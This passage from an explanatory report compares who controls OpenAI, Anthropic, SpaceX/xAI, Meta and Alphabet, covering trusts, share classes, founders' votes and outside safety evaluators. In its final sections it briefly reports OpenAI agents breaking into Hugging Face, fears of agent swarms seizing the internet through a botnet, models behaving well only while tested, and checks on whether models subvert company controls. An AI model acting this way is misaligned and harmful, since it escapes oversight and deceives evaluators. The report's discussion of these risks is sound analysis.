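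Goldblatt also compares how OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the US Defense Department in early 2026. OpenAI had the more elaborate structure but did not visibly resist the government's demands, while Anthropic did. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader, not to the company's corporate form. The episode suggests that a safety committee is little help if the people running the company don't treat a government demand as a safety question, though one episode cannot prove that structure is unimportant.

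### What the Musk verdict left open

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a founding agreement about OpenAI's charitable purpose. He lost before a federal jury on May 18, 2026, because he had sued after the legal deadline (the statute of limitations), according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). His lawyer said he would appeal.

The claims failed because they were filed too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its original purpose, or whether the nonprofit received enough for what it gave up in 2025. It also did not release OpenAI from its commitments to the two states. The most useful result for outsiders may have been the trial testimony, which included Kolter's account of the two delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit.

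### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. In September Altman ruled out going public that year, so 2027 is the earliest likely date, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. In November the company reportedly raised about $11 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The filing's terms on control are not yet public. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* explains that a confidential filing lets regulators review a company's disclosures before investors see them. OpenAI must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Bracy belongs to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of nonprofit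 control.

If the Class N share survives, the Foundation would still control OpenAI after a listing. OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, but the memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, investors would need $2 million of shares, down from $25 billion, to sue over how directors balance profit and mission. But most people who buy shares want a return, so they would be more likely to sue for profit than for caution.

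### Who can see, stop, remove and change?

Altman and his staff have the most information about OpenAI. The Foundation's directors see what the company reports to them, and Kolter has a right to any extra safety information that goes to the company's board. Senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, but those meetings are private. The company must also publish a yearly report on its mission, but had not published one by early September 2026. Employees might supply some of the missing information, though OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may discourage them.

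Altman, the company's board and the safety committee can each stop a release. The committee is the only one required to consider nothing but the mission, and it has used its power to stop a release at least twice. An attorney general would have to sue, as California did in November over the Hugging Face break-in.

The Foundation can remove any of the company's directors, and through them it can remove the chief executive. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors without an outside vote. The attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation keeps company directors who act against the mission, but a lawsuit would take longer than releasing a model.

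The Foundation's board also has the most power over the rules. It can agree to change the company's mission or give up the Class N share after giving California 21 days' notice, which allows Bonta's office time to sue but no veto. OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum without the state's consent, so a future board could not drop its commitments on its own. Still, the nine directors who sit on both boards could propose a change for the company and then approve it for the charity. Kolter and Christiano would be the only voters who don't also sit on the company's board.

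## Who controls Anthropic?

OpenAI's nonprofit chooses every director of the company. At Anthropic, a group of trustees chooses four of the seven directors, and the company's seven founders cast most of the votes that fill the other three seats. The founders gained that power when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic had given the trustees their power earlier, because its founders thought company law gave directors too little reason to protect the public.

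### How Anthropic designed the trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this pushes directors toward profit, while AI could do great harm to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over the risk. It therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and would eventually elect most of its directors.

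The trustees elect directors through a special class of shares, Class T, and their power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the plan, which the three helped draft as the company's lawyers. The trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. It called the trust an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes.

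Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also notify the trustees before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

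The trust's purpose is the same as Anthropic's, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Unlike most trusts, it has no beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The company can enforce the trust's terms in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Morley and his colleagues mention no such right for the public.

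### A majority with an empty seat

The trustees' appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board on April 14, 2026, when the company announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes the announcement.

The majority might have come sooner. An earlier charter set the last stage for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. In 2024, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported that the company had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. So the trustees may have been slow to use their rights, depending on which money the board counted and when it determined that the threshold had been met.

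The trust's directors soon lost their working majority. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that interprets the September charter. That left three directors in the trust's seats: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

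Under the September charter, the chief executive breaks tied board votes. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided. The trustees could have prevented this by appointing a fourth director. The trust also had a vacancy among its trustees, with only four of five places filled in October.

### The founders' share

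Anthropic's first draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to new investors, gave the founders no special voting rights. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts, notes that Anthropic added them in a later version. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the change.

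The result was five share classes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) describe them as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
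| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The "general vote" covers almost everything stockholders decide except electing the trust's directors. Class F and Class T have one share each. Anthropic's Class N shares, which are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N, give Amazon and Google no ordinary votes. Anthropic put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund.

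The founders own ordinary shares as well. After the listing, each has about 3.2% of Class A. Since Class A carries 49.9% of the general vote, each founder's own shares carry 3.2% × 49.9%, or about 1.6%, of all votes. Financial Express gives the same figure. Together the founders cast:

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%

All other holders cast the remaining 38.7% of the votes. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

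Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority of them directs the Class F share. Four founders who agree can therefore cast 56.5% of the general vote, even if the other three and every other stockholder oppose them. Anyone else can win a general vote only by persuading some of the founders.

If one founder leaves or abstains, the remaining founders could split evenly. The Class F votes would then be divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of Class F votes count in favour too. Outside investors own most of Class A, so they could decide the result in that case.

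### How long the founders can keep control

The 50.1% stays the same if the founders sell shares or the company issues new ones. If the seven founders gave away 80% of their own shares, as they have pledged, and the recipients voted independently, the founders would still cast about 52% of the votes. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of their own shares and keep a say over the Class F share.

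A shareholder can give shares to charity and keep the right to vote them. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei has irrevocable rights to vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold assets for charity.

The founders' share of the vote is already much larger than their share of the company. Before the listing, The Information reported that Amodei owned about 2% of the company, according to The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power*. The other founders have similar stakes, so the seven together would own about 14% of the company and cast 61% of the general vote.

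The Class F share has no expiry date and ends only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If three remain and a majority of them is enough to direct the share, two people could decide most stockholder votes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the share to outlast the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. If so, the founders could keep their voting majority throughout the decisions the trust was meant to influence.

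### What the founders can and cannot decide

The founders can choose the three directors the trustees do not choose. They can also defeat any proposal from other stockholders, such as a request for a safety report, and refuse an unwanted merger. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors of this and cautioned that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of investors.

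The founders cannot use these votes to remove the trust's directors or to order the board to release a model. Delaware law also generally requires a board to approve a merger or a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. Either the founders or a united majority of trust-appointed directors could therefore block a merger that the other wanted.

The founders have the advantage in daily business because they run much of the company. Besides the Amodeis, Tom Brown is in charge of computing, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, Sam McCandlish is chief architect, Jack Clark leads the Anthropic Institute, and Chris Olah leads interpretability research, the study of how models work internally. The directors appointed by the trust have to judge proposals from people who know far more about the models than they do.

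### Can the trust remove Amodei?

Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that the trust can appoint and remove most directors and, through them, remove him as chief executive, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. But in late 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson had told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" even after choosing a majority of the board.

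The two statements are compatible because the trustees cannot dismiss an executive themselves, but they choose most of the board, which can. NDTV Profit found the same indirect power in the prospectus.

With all seven board seats full, the trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei on their own. With one of those four seats empty, the remaining three would not be a majority of six, so the trustees would have to fill the seat first or win over another director. Loops notes that the chief executive loses the tie-breaking vote when he has a conflict of interest, but a tied vote would not dismiss him anyway.

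The trustees also cannot tell directors how to vote. Directors have a legal duty to use their own judgement and consider stockholders' interests. If one of the four refused to dismiss Amodei, the trustees could replace that director and the new board could vote again. Trustees prepared to do this could probably secure his dismissal legally, but everyone would know about the conflict in advance.

The founders could keep Amodei on the board while someone else ran the company, because their votes control the three seats that do not belong to the trust. If he also remained in Founder LLC, he would keep his vote over the Class F share. His successor would have to work with a group of founders who could block the company's largest transactions.

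Staff could still overturn a dismissal, as they did at OpenAI. In November 2023 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told investors and customers that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. Hadfield's answer is more convincing. The trust has a clearer legal route to dismissal than it had in 2023, but employees could still leave, and Anthropic's other founders would probably have great influence over whether they did.

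Money might be less of a problem for Anthropic than it was for OpenAI. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so its directors would not need to satisfy investors within days. But Mowshowitz reports that it owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If the payments are even, they come to $45 billion to $64 billion a year, which would use up the cash in two to three years if revenue stopped. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, but Anthropic has promised to pay each of them more than $100 billion "regardless of actual usage".

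### What became of the failsafe

The 2023 design included a stockholder failsafe, which let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise over time, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as the stakes grew. Any other change needed the agreement of the trustees and either the stockholders or, until the trustees could choose most directors, the board.

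Fortune called this failsafe a "kill switch" in June 2026. Investors who disliked a costly safety decision could have used it to remove the people who made the decision possible. Morley and his colleagues defended it as protection for stockholders against trustees who misused their position. Both descriptions are fair, because investors could have used the failsafe whether or not the trustees had behaved badly.

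By September 2026 the charter contained no such override, according to loops. It let Anthropic turn the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trustees and a supermajority of several share classes agreed. Loops presumed that a failsafe survived in the separate trust agreement, but outsiders could not check because Anthropic had not published that agreement.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares carry votes on limited matters, and how many votes an employee has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Class E ends when the founders' Class F share does, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust will run Anthropic after that.

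If he is right, the power to overrule the trustees has moved from investors toward people inside the company. Investors would find it harder to end the trust to raise profits. But the founders are among the people the trust is supposed to check, and to overrule the trustees they would need help only from their own staff. Employees who have pledged their shares to charity have less to gain personally from a high share price, but they may still trust their managers more than trustees they have never met.

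Depending on the majority required, this power could be easy or nearly impossible to use. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated and not very reliable summary, gives thresholds of 75% and later 85% for earlier versions of the failsafe. If 75% of the general vote were enough today, the founders would need about a third of the other votes, and at 85% they would need about three-fifths. Other investors, with only 39% of the vote, could not reach either threshold without the founders.

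That calculation is only an illustration, because a charter can require classes of stock to vote separately. The majority actually required, and whether the trustees must ever consent, depend on the charter Anthropic adopted for the listing and on the trust agreement. The September charter came before the founders' share, so neither it nor the 2023 announcement is enough to establish whether investors can still use the failsafe.

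### Objections to the trust

Loops calls on Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that the trustees appear to have signed. The voting agreement could matter as much as the trust agreement, because if it bound the trustees to appoint certain kinds of directors, they would have less freedom to choose than the charter suggests. Anthropic's lawyers have described parts of the arrangement, but they wrote it, and their description is a poor substitute for the full text. Anthropic has been more open about the prospectus, and anyone can now compare all seven drafts.

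Critics also object to the founders' influence over who becomes a trustee. The founders were running Anthropic when its board picked the first five trustees, and Dario Amodei has a right to be consulted about new ones. The company's lawyers say that consulting him maintains a close working relationship and that the trustees still make the choice. This defence is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the trustees had ever appointed someone over the company's objections and disclosed it.

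The trustees' expertise has also changed. The original group included the safety researcher Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from that group. In October 2026 the other trustees were the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

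Anthropic always meant to include trustees from national security, public policy and social enterprise, and Bernanke has more experience of running a powerful institution in a crisis than most AI researchers. The trustees appoint directors and don't have to test models themselves, but they do need to notice when directors have accepted a weak argument for releasing a model. Without an AI specialist among them, they depend more on what the company tells them.

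The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they appoint do. Narasimhan holds 176,050 shares, and Hastings and Liddell each have rights to 9,410. Before the listing, Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million worth of shares, and a charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in up to $300 million worth. These are ordinary arrangements for directors, and Hastings would not personally own the fund's shares. But directors decide whether to give up revenue for safety, and these directors have a financial interest in that decision.

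The founders' new votes raise the most serious objection. In 2023 Anthropic presented the trust as a new kind of stockholder that would make directors answer to the public's interests. Anthropic has now given a majority of the general vote to seven executives whom the directors are supposed to supervise. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company called these executives "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus and argued that their control would protect it from market pressure.

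The founders' record, including their refusal to drop limits on military use, gives that reply some weight. A takeover by an investor who cared only about profit would be dangerous, and seven people are harder to corrupt than one. But the trust could already keep such an investor from choosing most of the board. The Class F share extends that protection to the other three seats and to mergers, and it also protects the founders from investors who might think them reckless. The share gives the public no say, because the public cannot vote in Founder LLC.

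### Exemptions after the listing

Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, it has used one of the resulting exemptions to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise consist of independent directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that most directors are still independent, including everyone on the audit and pay committees.

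The exemption mainly affects governance outside the trust's own board seats, since the trustees fill those seats whatever the committee thinks. Daniela Amodei, who is president and also chairs the board, now helps to oversee rules that apply to her and her brother. Anthropic also has a board committee for safety and risk, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is a founder.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share ends, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. On a board of seven, split into groups of two, two and three, winning a majority would take at least two annual elections.

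A buyer could not win a board majority while the trust still chooses four directors. The staggered terms would give more protection if the Class T share were gone. The directors would then still have to follow Anthropic's rules about its public benefit purpose, but no trustee could remove them for following those rules badly.

### The four questions

Anthropic's executives and staff have the most access to information about the company. Its directors and trustees can ask for information, though the company can withhold some of it from the trustees. The listing gives the public regular financial reports and a long list of risks, but not the right to inspect an unreleased model. The listing also makes it easier for investors to sue over how directors balance profit and the public benefit, since they now need only $2 million of shares in a company expected to be worth $1.5 trillion.

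Anthropic's chief executive and board can each stop a model's release, but its trustees have no direct veto. If the trustees thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them, and the company would keep working in the meantime. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself. No public dispute has yet shown whether Anthropic's trustees would act in time.

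The directors can dismiss Amodei. The trustees can remove most of the directors, and the founders can remove the rest. Ordinary investors cannot remove anyone without the founders' help unless the founders are deadlocked. Each trustee faces a yearly vote by the other trustees, and the company or certain stockholders can sue the trustees if they break the trust's terms.

Changing the rules usually requires both the founders' votes and the approval of the board, where the trust can fill most of the seats. But if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the founders can change or override the trust's own powers with enough support from employees, even if the trustees object.

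## What checks remain where founders or a parent company hold the votes?

Anthropic's founders have to share their board with directors the trustees choose. Elon Musk at SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet have enough votes to elect every director. SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it bought Musk's company xAI, and it listed on Nasdaq in June. None of these three companies has a body charged with protecting its mission, so any check on the founders has to come from ordinary company law, the courts, customers or staff.

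### Votes and ownership

| Holder | Company | Share of votes | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | SpaceX | 82% | About 40%, or 48% with unearned shares and options |
| Zuckerberg | Meta | 60.8% | 13.5% |
| Page | Alphabet | 27.4% | At least 3.2%, probably about 6% |
| Brin | Alphabet | 25.3% | 5.9% |

The voting figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and from the 2026 proxy statements that Meta and Alphabet sent to shareholders before their annual meetings. At all three companies, the founders' supervoting shares carry ten votes each.

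The stake reported in The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* includes options and 1.3 billion restricted shares. Without them, Musk owns about 4.8 billion of the remaining 11.8 billion shares. He keeps most of the restricted shares only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people, and the rest only if it builds enormous data centres away from Earth. He can already vote all the restricted shares, which carry about a fifth of the votes in the company.

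Alphabet also has nonvoting shares, which the ownership table in its proxy statement leaves out. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 12.1 billion shares of all kinds. FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026) lists about 360 million nonvoting shares for Brin, roughly one for each of his supervoting shares. If Page holds the two kinds in the same proportion as Brin, he owns about 6.4% of the company.

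Page and Brin have a majority of Alphabet's votes only when they agree, so if they disagree, the other shareholders decide. Neither of them is chief executive, and together they can replace Sundar Pichai, who is, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg control the votes that decide whether they keep their own jobs.

### How SpaceX protects Musk

A board can normally dismiss a chief executive without asking shareholders, but SpaceX's charter takes that power away in Musk's case. Removing him as chief executive, chairman or director requires a majority vote of the Class B supervoting shares, and he holds more than 90% of them. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which fund overseers pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only if he votes against himself.

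Class B also elects 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B shares exist. When Musk sells a Class B share, it normally becomes an ordinary share with one vote, so the buyer does not join the class. He could sell every share he has already earned and still hold over 70% of Class B through restricted shares he cannot sell, which would let him choose most of the board and keep his job. He can also pass Class B shares to family members with their extra votes intact, so his control could outlast him.

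In July 2025 Musk told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough control to keep the company on a good course, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. At SpaceX he has the kind of control he said he should not have at Tesla, and that Brockman and Sutskever refused to give him at OpenAI.

### Lost safeguards at xAI and DeepMind

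xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. State law required an outsider to assess its effect on society and the environment every year, and required the company to publish a report, according to The Decoder. xAI gave up this status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI.

According to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting, xAI never published an impact report. A year after xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation, Musk's lawyer was still describing it as one in court filings.

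DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence after Google bought the company in 2014. According to The Verge Today, they proposed a nonprofit legal structure because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that they also suggested a partial spin-out. Google ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

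The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had similar fears about control by one company, but DeepMind's founders had much less leverage. Google already owned DeepMind and was paying for its large losses. DeepMind was not a charity, so no attorney general could demand that any part of it stay independent. The ethics board could advise Google, but its members worked for the company they might have needed to overrule.

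### Newer laboratories and DeepSeek

Private companies disclose less than public ones about who controls them. Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI, and the terms of its 2025 fundraising reportedly gave her a board vote that outweighed those of all the other directors combined. If so, the other directors could not dismiss her the way OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Little is publicly known about voting rights at Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 and began leading as chief executive in 2025.

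The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly owned about 84% of DeepSeek in 2024. A stake that large would stop other investors from overruling him, but not the Chinese government.

### What shareholders can do

Shareholders can still vote on proposals, even when they cannot pass them. At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, a proposal to end unequal voting failed with 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favour. By the same calculation, just over half of the other votes supported a proposal to report results separately for each share class, which also failed.

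Votes on shareholder proposals embarrass a founder more than they restrain him, and other shareholders do not always want more caution. A proposal to link Meta executives' pay to child safety received 3.4% of the vote, so it would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. A request for a report on how Meta uses outside data in its AI received 10.2%, or at least a quarter of the votes that were not his. A human rights proposal in 2025 won more than 46% of the independent vote, according to the calculation in ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026).

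SpaceX makes it harder to put a proposal to a vote. Shareholders need at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, and must solicit support from the holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold only about 18% of the votes, so they cannot meet that requirement without asking for his support.

Shareholders can also sue. Meta and Alphabet are Delaware companies, and *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* explains that Delaware directors must try to monitor the risks most critical to the business. This duty does not cover what they decide, so a board that carefully studied a dangerous model and then released it would probably have complied.

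SpaceX is a Texas company, and Mint reports that only shareholders who together own 3% of its stock can bring certain lawsuits. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth $45 billion. A Tesla investor with nine shares persuaded a court to cancel Musk's pay package, although Musk won it back on appeal. SpaceX's bylaws also send disputes to a specialised Texas court or, if a court refuses to transfer them there, to private arbitration. Arbitration would make it harder for investors to sue together and keep more evidence from the public. Outsiders learned about the two delays at OpenAI only because Musk's lawsuit against that company went to an open trial.

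### Disclosure, directors, customers and staff

Listed companies must not mislead investors, but they can meet that duty while disclosing very little about AI. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* notes that Meta's entire AI risk warning for 2025 was one sentence, which said that its AI initiatives might not succeed and that this could hurt the business. Alphabet and Microsoft publish much more in voluntary reports, but their chief executives do not certify those reports the way they certify the annual accounts.

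Courts also treat precise claims more strictly than vague ones. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes a case in which a judge let investors sue over the claim that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business, had taken the "human out of the loop". Investors could test that claim against the fact that remote operators intervened every four or five miles. The judge dismissed complaints about the vaguer phrase "fully driverless". Such rulings give a company's lawyers a reason to word its safety promises vaguely.

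Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* classes 11 of Meta's 12 board nominees as independent. Meta's directors could lawfully dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then replace them. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. SpaceX's audit committee, whose first two members are independent, reviews deals in which directors or executives have a personal interest. These reviews do more to protect investors' money than to protect the public from a dangerous model.

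Customers and staff can still leave. But Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so it would lose little if businesses stopped using its AI models, and SpaceX has income from rockets and satellites. A walkout by AI researchers would hurt either company but leave its other businesses running, whereas OpenAI would have had little left if its staff had carried out their threat to leave in 2023.

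People harmed by Meta's products have influenced the company more than its shareholders have. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenager. It awarded $4.2 million against Meta, which the company earns in less than an hour. In August, according to The Straits Times, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised them. The maximum is about 30% of Meta's 2025 profit, enough to matter even to a founder who can't be outvoted. But the settlement came after the harm, and a settlement would be little use after a catastrophe.

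### The case for and against founder control

A founder with a secure majority can give up profit without losing the company. If Zuckerberg delayed a model for a year, investors could complain or sell their shares, but they could not replace him with someone who would release it. Musk made a related argument at Tesla. He wanted more votes before building up its AI because he feared activist investors would take over.

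Alphabet has shown some restraint of this kind. After consulting more than 50 outside experts, it released AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, through a controlled server instead of publishing the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI, where no one person holds a majority of the votes, have also restricted models, so the example does not show that such restraint requires founder control.

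The same protection covers a founder who is mistaken or reckless. CII (2026), an association of large investors, argues for one vote per share because that keeps a board accountable to all shareholders. Founders may also have strong financial reasons to hurry. Musk's restricted shares, for example, depend partly on SpaceX's market value, and the last milestone is $7.5 trillion.

Research on older companies supports the investors' concern. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, compared insiders' share of the votes with their share of the profits at American companies with two share classes. The wider the gap, the more chief executives were paid, the more often managers made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value, and the less each dollar of company cash was worth to outside investors.

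The study measured losses to shareholders, not danger to the public. In some of its figures, a founder who gave up profit for safety might look much like one who wasted money, though high pay and bad acquisitions are harder to excuse. Equal votes per share would also shift power mainly to investment funds, and the vote on child safety at Meta suggests that they would not always use it to protect the public.

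### The four questions

| | SpaceX (xAI) | Meta | Alphabet (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see what it does? | Musk and his staff; directors see what they ask for or receive | Zuckerberg and his staff; directors see what they ask for or receive | Pichai and his staff; Page and Brin as directors |
| Who can stop it? | Musk, or a board he elects | Zuckerberg, or a board he elects | Pichai, or a board that Page and Brin elect |
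| Who can remove those in charge? | Only Musk can remove Musk | The board can dismiss Zuckerberg, but he can replace the board | The board can dismiss Pichai; Page and Brin together can replace the board |
| Who can change the rules? | Musk and his board | Zuckerberg and his board | Page and Brin together, with the board |

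## What can auditors, employees and rival companies check?

Directors and shareholders know mostly what management tells them. Auditors, employees and competitors can sometimes find out more, but what they learn does little good unless certain conditions are met.

An inspector needs access to whatever might reveal a problem, which at an AI company includes unreleased models, training records and the staff who work on them. The company should not choose or pay the inspector, because someone who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The inspector also needs freedom to publish, and somebody must have the duty and the power to act on the findings, because publication alone cannot force a company to fix a problem.

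According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has a similar list of what evaluators need: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise matters because a model may behave well only while someone is testing it. The list doesn't require anyone to act on what evaluators find.

### Amodei's offer to outside evaluators

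On September 12, 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow down. AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply that summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

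His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

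The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei admitted that Anthropic's own reports could not replace these checks, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors act for the state and do not need the bank's permission to be there.

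Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In the replies quoted by The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, neither Musk nor Hassabis promised to admit evaluators.

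Later that month six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under such an arrangement, the company's own directors are the ones expected to act on a bad audit.

### What the evaluators received

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio,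 a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

The agreements OpenAI announced in November are narrower. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and Goodfire will study what happens inside them during training. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and Transluce will judge whether the company's alignment tests are adequate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

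However, Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI can also limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes, which would make Apollo's conclusions harder for others to check.

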